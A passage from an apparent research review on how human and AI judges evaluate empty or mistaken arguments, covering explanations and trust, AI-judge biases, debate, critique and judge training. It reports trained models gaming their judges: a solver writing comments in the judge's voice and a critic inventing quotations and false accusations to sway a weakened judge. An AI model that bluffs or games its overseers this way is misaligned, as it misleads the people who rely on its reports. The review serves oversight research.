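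The paper can't support a claim about which style of rebuttal people prefer until someone resolves a contradiction between its abstract and its results. According to the abstract, people preferred reciprocal rebuttals to evidence-based ones, which would suggest that style matters more than evidence. But the evidence-based style, which the paper calls justification, had better average ranks. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5's replies averaged 2.56 in the justification style and 2.93 in the reciprocity style, while human-written replies averaged 2.19 and 2.24.

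It found more clearly that people preferred the human-written replies in both styles. These replies made fewer claims than GPT-3.5's and were more specific and less polite.

The style labels are also a poor guide to content. One post proposed that parents who refuse to vaccinate their children should have to sign a form accepting accountability. GPT-3.5, instructed to write a justification-style reply, began by objecting that compulsory vaccination violates personal freedom. The post hadn't proposed compulsory vaccination, since the form was for parents who refuse.

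### Do explanations help people reject wrong AI answers?

People increasingly encounter arguments as explanations attached to AI answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether AI answers were correct, with either no explanation or one of several kinds. They rated the model's own reasoning traces as helpful 56.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any kind of explanation. They gave the highest ratings to explanations written after the answer and independently of how the model had reached it.

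The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. When participants found an explanation unhelpful, they trusted all answers less, right or wrong, so they caught more wrong answers without getting better at telling them from right ones. In Cai and colleagues' study, AI judges of image questions similarly became more lenient when explanations were plausible.

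Those explanations had content. For empty ones, the findings are mixed. According to the studies that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews:

- A system that recommended healthy choices gained as much trust from a placebic explanation as from a real one.
- Placebic explanations strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier, compared with no explanation.
- They raised trust when people believed that a human had written them, but not when people believed that a machine had.
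- They made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

So people may judge empty reasons more strictly when they come from a machine than from a person. If so, this strictness won't protect readers when a model's text is presented under a human name.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding an explanation never increased the trust people reported. It lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, and people distrusted the worst one whatever explanation came with it. However, they were labelling the same items themselves, so they could see when the classifier was wrong, which people reading a policy recommendation usually can't do.

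*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people often equated "understandable" decisions with fair ones, and tolerated errors more when the process seemed transparent. This finding and the jury's first impression of the legal judgments in Karp and colleagues' study both suggest that readers who stop examining a text once it seems clear are most at risk of being misled. None of these experiments varied time, expertise and stakes together, so it's hard to say which of the three protects people most.

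### AI judges and visible structure

AI judges have preferences, even though they don't get tired or bored and they read every sentence. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) compared two ways of having a model analyse a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through separate steps: finding unstated assumptions, looking for what was missing, identifying patterns and arguing against its own conclusions. The 758 documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

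All three AI judges preferred the structured version. Its lead ranged from 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6, from 9.4% to 25.3% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and from 7.6% to 26.9% with the open-weight model GLM-5. Judges from two model families also preferred it in 96.2% of direct comparisons without scoring criteria, so the rubric didn't cause the preference.

Of four human experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges thought the structured version's best feature was that it made assumptions explicit, but the experts who preferred the single-prompt version thought these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

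The study shows that an AI judge can have a strong and consistent preference where people who know the subject have no consensus. Four people in three fields are too few to establish what experts in general prefer. The result also doesn't show that the AI judges rewarded empty text. The experts were looking for information they didn't already have, which is a different standard from support. An obvious assumption may still be the warrant an argument needs, and a reader from outside the field may be glad to see it.

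*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) found the same contrast in fiction. An AI judge that combined five set-ups preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, but only 58% of human votes favored them. Combining the set-ups didn't create this gap, since each one alone preferred the reasoning models in 87% to 99% of decisive comparisons. The judge had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, but that agreement didn't carry over to stories by newer models.

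Differences of this kind also appear in expert work that is closer to argument. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,563 peer reviews and argue that a review an AI judge calls analytical is not the same as one a human committee calls high quality. The analysts in *GroundWork* (2026) considered how a piece of evidence fitted into an argument, but also its source's authority, its age, its method and whether it applied to the case at hand. Their criteria differed by field. A judge that sees only the argument's structure can't assess most of these things.

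Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* that superficial signs of reasoning can bias AI judges. Using a reasoning model as the judge is not a complete remedy, since Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* that reasoning models are better judges but still biased.

### What a judge has to see

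An AI judge can miss a factual error when it doesn't see the source material. In one case from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had three retrieved passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. An AI judge that saw only this cautious, fluent reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

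Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho repeated this comparison on seven public datasets. They ran each judge with and without the material that the text was supposed to be consistent with, and kept the model and instructions the same. They measured *balanced accuracy* on 1,100 claims that people had already labelled as supported or unsupported. This is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

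The judges Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

Judges without the source were sometimes too suspicious rather than gullible. On sentences from news summaries, a judge that couldn't see the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. If we counted only the errors caught, the judge would seem to do worse with the article.

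Other kinds of help backfired:

- *Checking for contradictions.* Kumar and colleagues gave a judge without the source a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer. The share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, because the wrong answers were consistent with themselves.
- *A wrong source.* With a document that belonged to a different question, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per correct answer. It made 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one.
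- *A model answer.* A correct summary written by a person, placed next to the article, raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. The judge apparently treated anything that wasn't in the model summary as unsupported. On questions with a single right answer, though, a reference answer helped.

A judge's mistakes do further damage when a model acts on them. In one experiment, a program checked how many requirements a model met when following detailed instructions. The model met 84% at first, but 70% after revising its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. It met 87% when told to revise without feedback, and 90% when given an accurate list of the failed requirements. Hiding the whole instruction is an extreme condition, but feedback from a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed constraints did nearly as much harm.

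The study tested a theory borrowed from cybernetics, the science of control systems. Only 32 of its 81 specific predictions met the standard the researchers had set in advance. The practical results are better supported than the theory, because the main ones rely on human labels or automatic checks.

They concern mistaken text more than empty text. A reader can often see that a justification is empty without any source, because "a forward-looking step" is no reason for Sunday opening whatever the documents say. But to detect an empty rebuttal or concession, a judge needs the conversation. "The library could close on Monday mornings" is a good answer to an objection about staff costs but not to one about noise. Similarly, a judge that sees only a chatbot's latest reply can't tell whether "you're right" led to any change in the claim.

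### Where AI judges are stricter than people

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence against the idea that AI judges overrate fluent text when its arguments are weak. It used 631 opening debate speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had scored every speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems built before modern chatbots produced the rest.

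Twenty-three models scored the same speeches, and the strong ones ranked them much as people did. Some agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, and surprisingly, OpenAI's o3 did too.

However, the strong judges gave lower scores, mostly to the machine-made speeches. Qwen-2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's speeches may flow well but have weak arguments, while speeches that a program stitched together from human-written arguments may have the opposite problem. The gap between AI judges and people was smaller for the stitched speeches, as one would expect if people gave more credit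 for flow and the AI judges gave more for arguments.

That reading is appealing but uncertain. The judges may have exaggerated every difference between good and bad speeches, or recognised old machine-written text and marked it down. They weren't strict with modern machine text, since strong AI judges rated GPT-4.1's speeches above those of the expert debaters. The original human ratings are older than GPT-4.1, so they can't be used to check that verdict.

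### When content wins

A legal study gives more direct evidence that content affects AI judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges (some the same model with different reasoning settings) then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win.

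Because these cases have no agreed right answer, the researchers couldn't count errors. Instead they measured how much the verdict depended on which model had written the argument. If two advocates win *m₁* and *m₂* of their *n* contests before the same judge, the judge's *persuadability* is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Each advocate argued both sides, so a judge that ignored the arguments would give each about half of the wins and score near 0. If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, the score is 0.25. Across the 20 judges, the score for the most lopsided pair of advocates ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, so the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time.

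A strong advocate might win by making better legal points or by presenting the same points better. To separate these, Suttle and Lillis matched a model against itself. One copy knew only the facts and the legal question, while the other also had a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the real arguments won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges.

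| Judge | GPT-4o as advocate: wins with the real arguments | GPT-5.1 as advocate: wins with the real arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% | 54.4% |

Content therefore mattered, but not much. Only one of the eight results, GPT-4o arguing before DeepSeek Chat, is statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. That figure assumes the trials are independent, so it is too low if the four judges ruled on many of the same arguments. But it makes sense that the summary helped GPT-4o more, since a weaker advocate is less likely to find the best arguments on its own.

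Better presentation or better use of the same material also seems to matter. If strong advocates won only because they knew more arguments, giving every advocate the real arguments should have narrowed the gaps between them. The gaps narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but none of the changes was significant.

Low persuadability isn't necessarily a virtue in a judge. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano was the least persuadable judge overall, but it changed its verdict in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments. It was also persuaded 82% of the time when given an argument for only one side. It evidently couldn't tell the competing arguments apart, so advocates gained little by arguing better. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11% of its verdicts when the order changed.

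AI judges differed in how they responded to the number of points in an argument. Four Qwen set-ups favoured advocates who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured those who made fewer. Padding a list of objections would therefore help a critic with some AI judges and hurt the critic with others.

Asking people with legal training didn't clearly settle which judges were right. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side, and the two agreed on only 100. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges also consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges may have responded to something the graduates didn't value, or to a real weakness the graduates missed.

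### Errors that people and AI judges share

Human and AI judges both accept more wrong answers when the answers come with a plausible, specific explanation. Both also do badly when they can't consult the material that would expose an error, either because they never received it or because they had no time to read it.

It is less certain that human and AI judges respond alike to purely empty reasons. Generic filler made Cai and colleagues' AI judges slightly more suspicious, and people's reactions to placebic explanations depended on the supposed source. Other tendencies seem specific to one kind of judge. The human experts and readers in these studies disagreed with each other about structured analyses and reasoning models' stories, while nearly all the AI judges leaned the same way.

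This matters to anyone who hopes to combine the two. Suppose that an AI judge misses a share *m₁* of empty arguments and a human reviewer misses a share *m₂*. If *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two judges each miss 30% of weakly supported arguments and their misses are unrelated, 9% of those arguments get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5% do.

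Suppose the human reviewer reads only what the AI judge has passed. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer still misses 30% of the empty arguments that remain. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer misses 65% of them (0.195 / 0.30), because the AI judge has already removed many of the ones a person would have caught. Measuring the reviewer's skill on ordinary text would then greatly overstate their reliability in this job.

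None of these studies had people and AI judges look for the same empty arguments, so they don't provide a value for *ρ*. Showing reviewers the AI judge's reasoning first is likely to raise *ρ*, as it probably did in Liang and colleagues' study of empty rhetoric. Giving both judges the same incomplete material also raises it, because neither can find an error that the material doesn't reveal. Adding more AI judges may help little, because they can share preferences too. The three in the structured-reasoning study came from different companies but still shared a preference that the experts didn't have.

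Errors that judges share are also hard to notice from their scores alone. If one judge's feedback guides a model's revisions and another judge with the same blind spot scores them, the scores will rise as the model learns to make errors that both judges miss. Kumar and colleagues avoided this in their revision experiments by scoring the results with a program or an answer key, but there is usually no program or answer key for scoring a philosophical argument or a safety plan.

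## Whether debate and critique expose empty arguments

A second judge adds little if it misses the same empty arguments as the first. In debate and critique, another model instead looks for faults in an argument and points them out to the judge. A judge that would otherwise miss an empty justification might notice it once an opponent asks what the reason is. But the judge might also believe an opponent's empty objection.

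### How debate and critique work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. A typical debate goes like this:

1. Two models, often copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers to a question.
2. They take turns, so each can attack what the other has written.
3. A weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
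4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the higher reward, and both models learn to argue in ways that win.

Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If so, models trained to win debates would learn to argue for true answers, and the judge would only have to settle the points in dispute.

In the best-known early success for debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had debaters argue about a story that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The judges answered questions about the story more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single advocate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage shrinks when the judges can read the story too. Some of the benefit apparently came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges hadn't seen. Quoting unseen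 evidence does little to expose an empty argument, because the judge already has the whole text and needs to notice what is missing from it.

In *critique*, one model lists the flaws in a piece of work, and the judge reads both the work and the list. This is simpler than debate because nobody has to defend the work or argue for the opposite view. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques.

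### Asking for the missing reason

Suppose two models debate whether the library should open on Sundays. The one in favour writes that Sunday opening would be "a forward-looking response to the needs of residents". Its opponent answers:

> Closing the building and lending e-books would be forward-looking too. Which residents can't use the library now, and how would Sunday opening help them?

The model in favour can reply that many residents work until after the library closes on weekdays, which gives the judge a reason to weigh. If it only repeats that Sunday opening would serve the community, the missing reason becomes easier to see.

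Pointing out that a reason is missing only helps if the judge checks that it really is. Anyone can write "you have given no reason" under a good argument as easily as under an empty one, and the experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues' dataset gave no credit for that complaint alone. The opponent here also shows that the stated reason would fit a different policy, and asks for a specific fact. The judge must then tell an answer from a restatement, without charitably supplying the answer itself. That takes the same skill as spotting the empty justification unaided, so being shown where to look helps a hurried or inattentive judge more than one that can't tell the difference.

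Now suppose that the model in favour opens with the good reason, that many residents work until after closing time. This time its opponent writes:

> This argument is fatally flawed. It overlooks the complex realities of municipal budgeting and fails to engage with the central question.

The reply includes no claim about what Sunday opening would cost or why the town couldn't pay. A judge that responds to the form of a refutation will mark down a sound argument, and would have judged it better without the debate. The model arguing in favour could ask for the missing reason, but only if the rules give it another turn.

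### When the flaw is hidden in a long argument

In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues had people debate physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which nobody could find the error. They called such arguments *obfuscated arguments*, and described how a debater can win with them even when asked for reasons.

In a simplified example, two debaters disagree about whether a number with hundreds of digits has smaller factors. The honest debater has run a standard test which shows that it does. The dishonest debater denies this by making two separate claims, that there are no such factors below some value X and that there are none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor, and that is far harder than showing that factors exist.

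The physics arguments had many more steps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check five at random. The judge has a 5% chance of checking the false step. Otherwise, the argument looks the same as an honest one with 100 true steps. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the same problem in terms of computation. The dishonest strategy takes little computation but forces an honest opponent to solve a much harder problem. Theorists have since designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to deal with this.

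An obfuscated argument is mistaken rather than empty. Its steps are relevant, and the conclusion would follow if they were all true, so an opponent who asks how any step supports the conclusion will get a proper answer.

The honest debater's best reply to an obfuscated argument may be "There is an error in here somewhere, but I can't tell you where", which looks just like an empty rebuttal. If the judge dismisses such replies, the dishonest debater wins, but if the judge accepts them, any critic can beat any long argument by saying the same thing.

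### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak AI judge decide if a stronger model's answer is right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judge saw both the problem and the answer. The critic could agree with the answer, so the setup was less adversarial than a standard debate. The main baseline was *consultancy*, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it with no reply. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, adds competition mathematics.

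They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge gets 1. The columns below show what the judge could read.

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
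| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
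| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

One critique raised the score by 0.07 to 0.19 over the answer alone for the Gemini, Claude and larger Qwen pairs, and made almost no difference for the others. Further rounds of rebuttal added little for any pair. Where debate beat consultancy in the original study, most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers.

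In all three mathematics rows, the judge scored 0.07 to 0.11 lower after reading the model's unopposed defence of its own answer than after reading the answer alone. Debate therefore looks better when compared with consultancy than with the answer alone. For gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but a judge that read no arguments scored 0.750.

The size of debate's lead over consultancy depends partly on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt cut the lead on programming for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Another researcher objected that macro-F1 can favour debate just because judges accept nearly everything in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem, and debate still clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows.

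According to the original study, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic has written. The gpt-oss judge checked less often when it had a critic. Among its correct verdicts on programming problems, the share in which it worked anything out for itself fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Instead, it summarised the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence. The judges that benefited from a critic did their own checking at least 91% of the time when one was present.

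Those checking rates may be too high. They come from reading the judge's written reasoning, and a model can write out a check without using it to reach its answer. They also cover only the judge's correct verdicts. In the update, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since critics tend to be wrong on questions that are hard for everyone. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly deferring to a better-informed critic.

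A judge that always agrees with the critic is fine as long as the critic is reliable. It will reject an empty argument whenever the critic does, but it will also reject a good argument whenever the critic raises an empty objection.

### Training a model against a critic

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained models on a judge's verdicts, in the experiment where a Gemini model trained on a weaker judge's approval learned to add comments in the judge's voice. They repeated the training with a critic. One copy of the model, the solver, answered a mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided eight times whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Training updated the model in both roles.

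Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the right answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). More impressively, accuracy with a critic stayed level after the peak instead of falling, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

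Some of this stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic's role, which could delay both harmful and useful changes in the model's behavior. But slower training alone wouldn't obviously produce a higher peak.

Late in training, the solver no longer wrote comments in the judge's voice, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. This is the most direct evidence that an opponent discourages empty justifications, but it is still indirect. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so a solver with the right answer was supposed to win even if its explanation was empty.

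Training with a critic seems to have moved some of the empty argument from the solution to the critique. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was prompted to confirm correct solutions. Some of its critiques identified steps that the solver really had skipped, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. This easily swayed the judge. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues describe critics insisting that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

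The researchers accept this up to a point, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty, and say the critic may even lie. That is reasonable if the only aim is a better solver, but such a critic doesn't help someone who wants to use its critique to decide whether to trust a document.

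Even in training, when the critic could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew long, it won almost every round and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but a critic may need more space than that to explain a subtle gap in an argument. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critique also helped, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a reply, though the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations.

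A critic can struggle to convince a judge of a true objection. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when it was rewarded for its own classifications, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

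Whether the critic needs training is unclear. To approximate training with less compute, the research group Arcadia Alignment sampled many solutions and critiques for each problem and selected the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, and selecting for more persuasive critics brought no clear further benefit. But in preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

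The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's method only chooses among answers a model already gives, whereas a long training run can teach the model to exploit a fixed critic's blind spots. The group's main results also cover only 28 questions.

All of these tasks have checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on tasks with no objective truth to judge against, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones. They say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to such tasks. A judge can test a critic's claim about a calculation by redoing the calculation, but it has no similar test for the claim that a policy "overlooks the wider picture" and has to recognise for itself that the objection is empty.

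### Discussion among judges

Judges can also debate each other. Several copies of a model discuss two answers, often in assigned roles such as critic, psychologist and scientist, then decide which is better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing judges the same pair of answers in both orders and counting how often the two verdicts conflicted. They used easy pairs, which came from models of very different ability, and hard pairs, which came from a single model.

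| Judge | Pairs | Conflicting verdicts, no discussion | Conflicting verdicts, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy | 12.9% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 38.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Easy | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 64.9% | 51.8% |

Discussion made verdicts less stable in three of the four comparisons, and changing the number of rounds, the roles or the order of speaking didn't prevent this. The exception is weak evidence that discussion helps, because Qwen3-30B's verdicts were unusually unstable before discussion in that comparison. In the study's main test, which involved no discussion, the same model gave conflicting verdicts on only 41% of hard pairs.

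Combining the verdicts of different models without discussion worked slightly better than the best single judge on the panel. For a panel of weaker models, conflicts fell from 13.3% to 11.6% on easy pairs and from 41.5% to 40.0% on hard ones.

Across 13 single judges, those with less consistent verdicts also made more errors on tests with known answers. The instability is therefore a sign of lower accuracy, although consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

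The result doesn't contradict the studies of debate before a judge, because the set-up is very different. In Kenton and colleagues' training, one model has an incentive to attack the answer and a separate judge decides. In these discussions every participant is a judge and none has an incentive to point out that another's objection has no substance, so an empty remark from one may influence the rest. The study doesn't establish that this is what went wrong, but it shows that more argument about an answer doesn't necessarily lead to a better judgement of it.

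### Critics that invent flaws

A critic can correctly say that something is wrong but misidentify the flaw. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* to detect this. It contains solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and the artificial language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore check both whether a model gave the right verdict and whether it noticed the actual flaw.

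In the programming part, GPT-4, a 2023 model, argued both that a program worked and that it didn't, for each of 648 short programs. About half of the programs had a bug. Programmers then looked for problems in the arguments. They found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments for the correct side, such as those that called a faulty program faulty.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues asked newer models to find those problems. The best model identified the same fault as the experts 77% of the time when an argument reached the wrong verdict on a program, but only 40% of the time when the argument reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. Individual programmers did worse, at 60% and 26%. The low human scores suggest that experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so the 40% partly reflects unclear cases. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But both people and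 models did worse when the verdict was right, which makes sense because a reader who agrees with a conclusion has less cause to question the reasons.

On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at finding the error. Elasky and colleagues scored their judges on verdicts, as did Kenton and colleagues, so in both studies a critic that rejected a wrong answer for an invented reason would have counted as a success.

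How often critics invent flaws depends heavily on what they gain by objecting. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with an answer, and their errors were mostly approvals of bad answers, especially on the grid puzzles. Kenton and colleagues' critic was rewarded only for making the judge doubt the solution, and it learned to bluff. Drucker and Mahowald's models had to object in every round, and people rejected most of the counterexamples they checked.

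Critics invent some flaws because they start writing before they have reasoned. Arcadia Alignment switched off its critic's private reasoning to save money. The critic then began listing flaws immediately, and often went through several false ones before it reached a real one. By then, the researchers write, the judge was very suspicious of it. A critic that reasons privately first could discard the false flaws before the judge sees them.

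Invented flaws cause the most errors when most of the work is sound. Suppose a critic reads 100 plans, 20 of which have a serious gap. It finds 18 of those gaps but also invents gaps in 24 of the 80 sound plans. A judge that trusts every objection will reject 42 plans, more than half of them sound. If the critic invents gaps in only 8 of the sound plans, the judge will reject 26, of which 8 are sound. That avoids 16 wrong rejections, while finding the last two real gaps would avoid only two wrong approvals.

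## Training judges and models to prefer supported arguments

A careless critic would do little to mislead a judge that could tell a real gap in a plan from an invented one. Developers can try to train such a judge, and can also train the models whose arguments it reads. Either way, they need a training signal that rewards arguments that are supported but not ones that only look supported. In debate, the signal comes from a judge who has heard an opponent. Other methods use expert ratings, experts' written reasons, a model's internal activations or known answers.

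### Teaching a judge to rate critiques like an expert

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, describes an attempt to make Qwen 3.6-27B rate critiques as the LMCA experts do. LMCA has many ratings but few written explanations for the model to imitate, so the researchers trained it to rate a critique without writing any reasoning.

They asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one, and the researchers used these probabilities instead of the digit itself. They rescaled the ten digits' probabilities to add up to 1, then calculated the average digit:

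expected rating = Σ k × p(k), for k from 0 to 9

If the model assigns a probability of 50% to a rating of 6, 30% to 7 and 20% to 8, its expected rating is 6.7. This number is the same every time, whereas a rating at the end of a chain of thought varies between attempts.

The obvious way to train this judge is to reward an expected rating close to the expert's. But suppose the expert's rating is 3. A judge that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 6 also averages 3, even though it treats the critique as either worthless or fairly good. The researchers avoided this by training all ten probabilities towards a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on the expert's rating *m*:

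target(k) ∝ e^(−(k − m)² / 2s²)

Here *s* sets the width of the curve. With *m* = 3 and an illustrative *s* of 1, the target is about 40% on 3, 24% each on 2 and 4, and 5% each on 1 and 5. The training loss is −Σ target(k) × log p(k), which is lowest when the judge's probabilities p(k) match the target. The loss penalizes near misses only lightly, which is appropriate when the experts' own ratings are uncertain.

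The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and training improved the judge's ranking of unseen critiques every time. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned in writing and had their ratings averaged over three attempts.

Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. In one test set, the untrained judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower (17 of 58), and to 10% of equally weak human-written ones (4 of 42). The trained judge gave no critique in either group 0.9 or more. The improved ranking shows that the trained judge had also become better at telling critiques apart, since greater strictness alone would explain only the lower scores.

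It is harder to establish what the judge had learned to detect. Since most model-written critiques in LMCA are weak, it could have improved by learning to give lower scores to prose that sounded model-written. The researchers tested this with reworded critiques, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained one, which rules out memorised phrases as the explanation. Even before training, the judge gave reworded critiques almost the same scores as the originals. If wording had led it to overrate weak critiques, rewording them should have changed their scores, unless the new versions were just as fluent.

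Mandarin translations change the surface of a text much more. In two of the five splits, the trained judge did worse on them than the untrained one. But the researchers had stopped after three passes through the training data, and longer training on one of the splits gave better results:

| Ranking error | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

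The longer run trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343, so a small number of expert ratings can apparently improve a judge greatly.

Neither test removes cues that survive both rewording and translation, such as length. A stricter test would replace the reason in a strong critique with an empty one, keep the length and layout the same, and check that the score falls.

The researchers did not train a model against this judge. They call that a natural next step, and expect the model to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

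### When a judge's own reasons become empty

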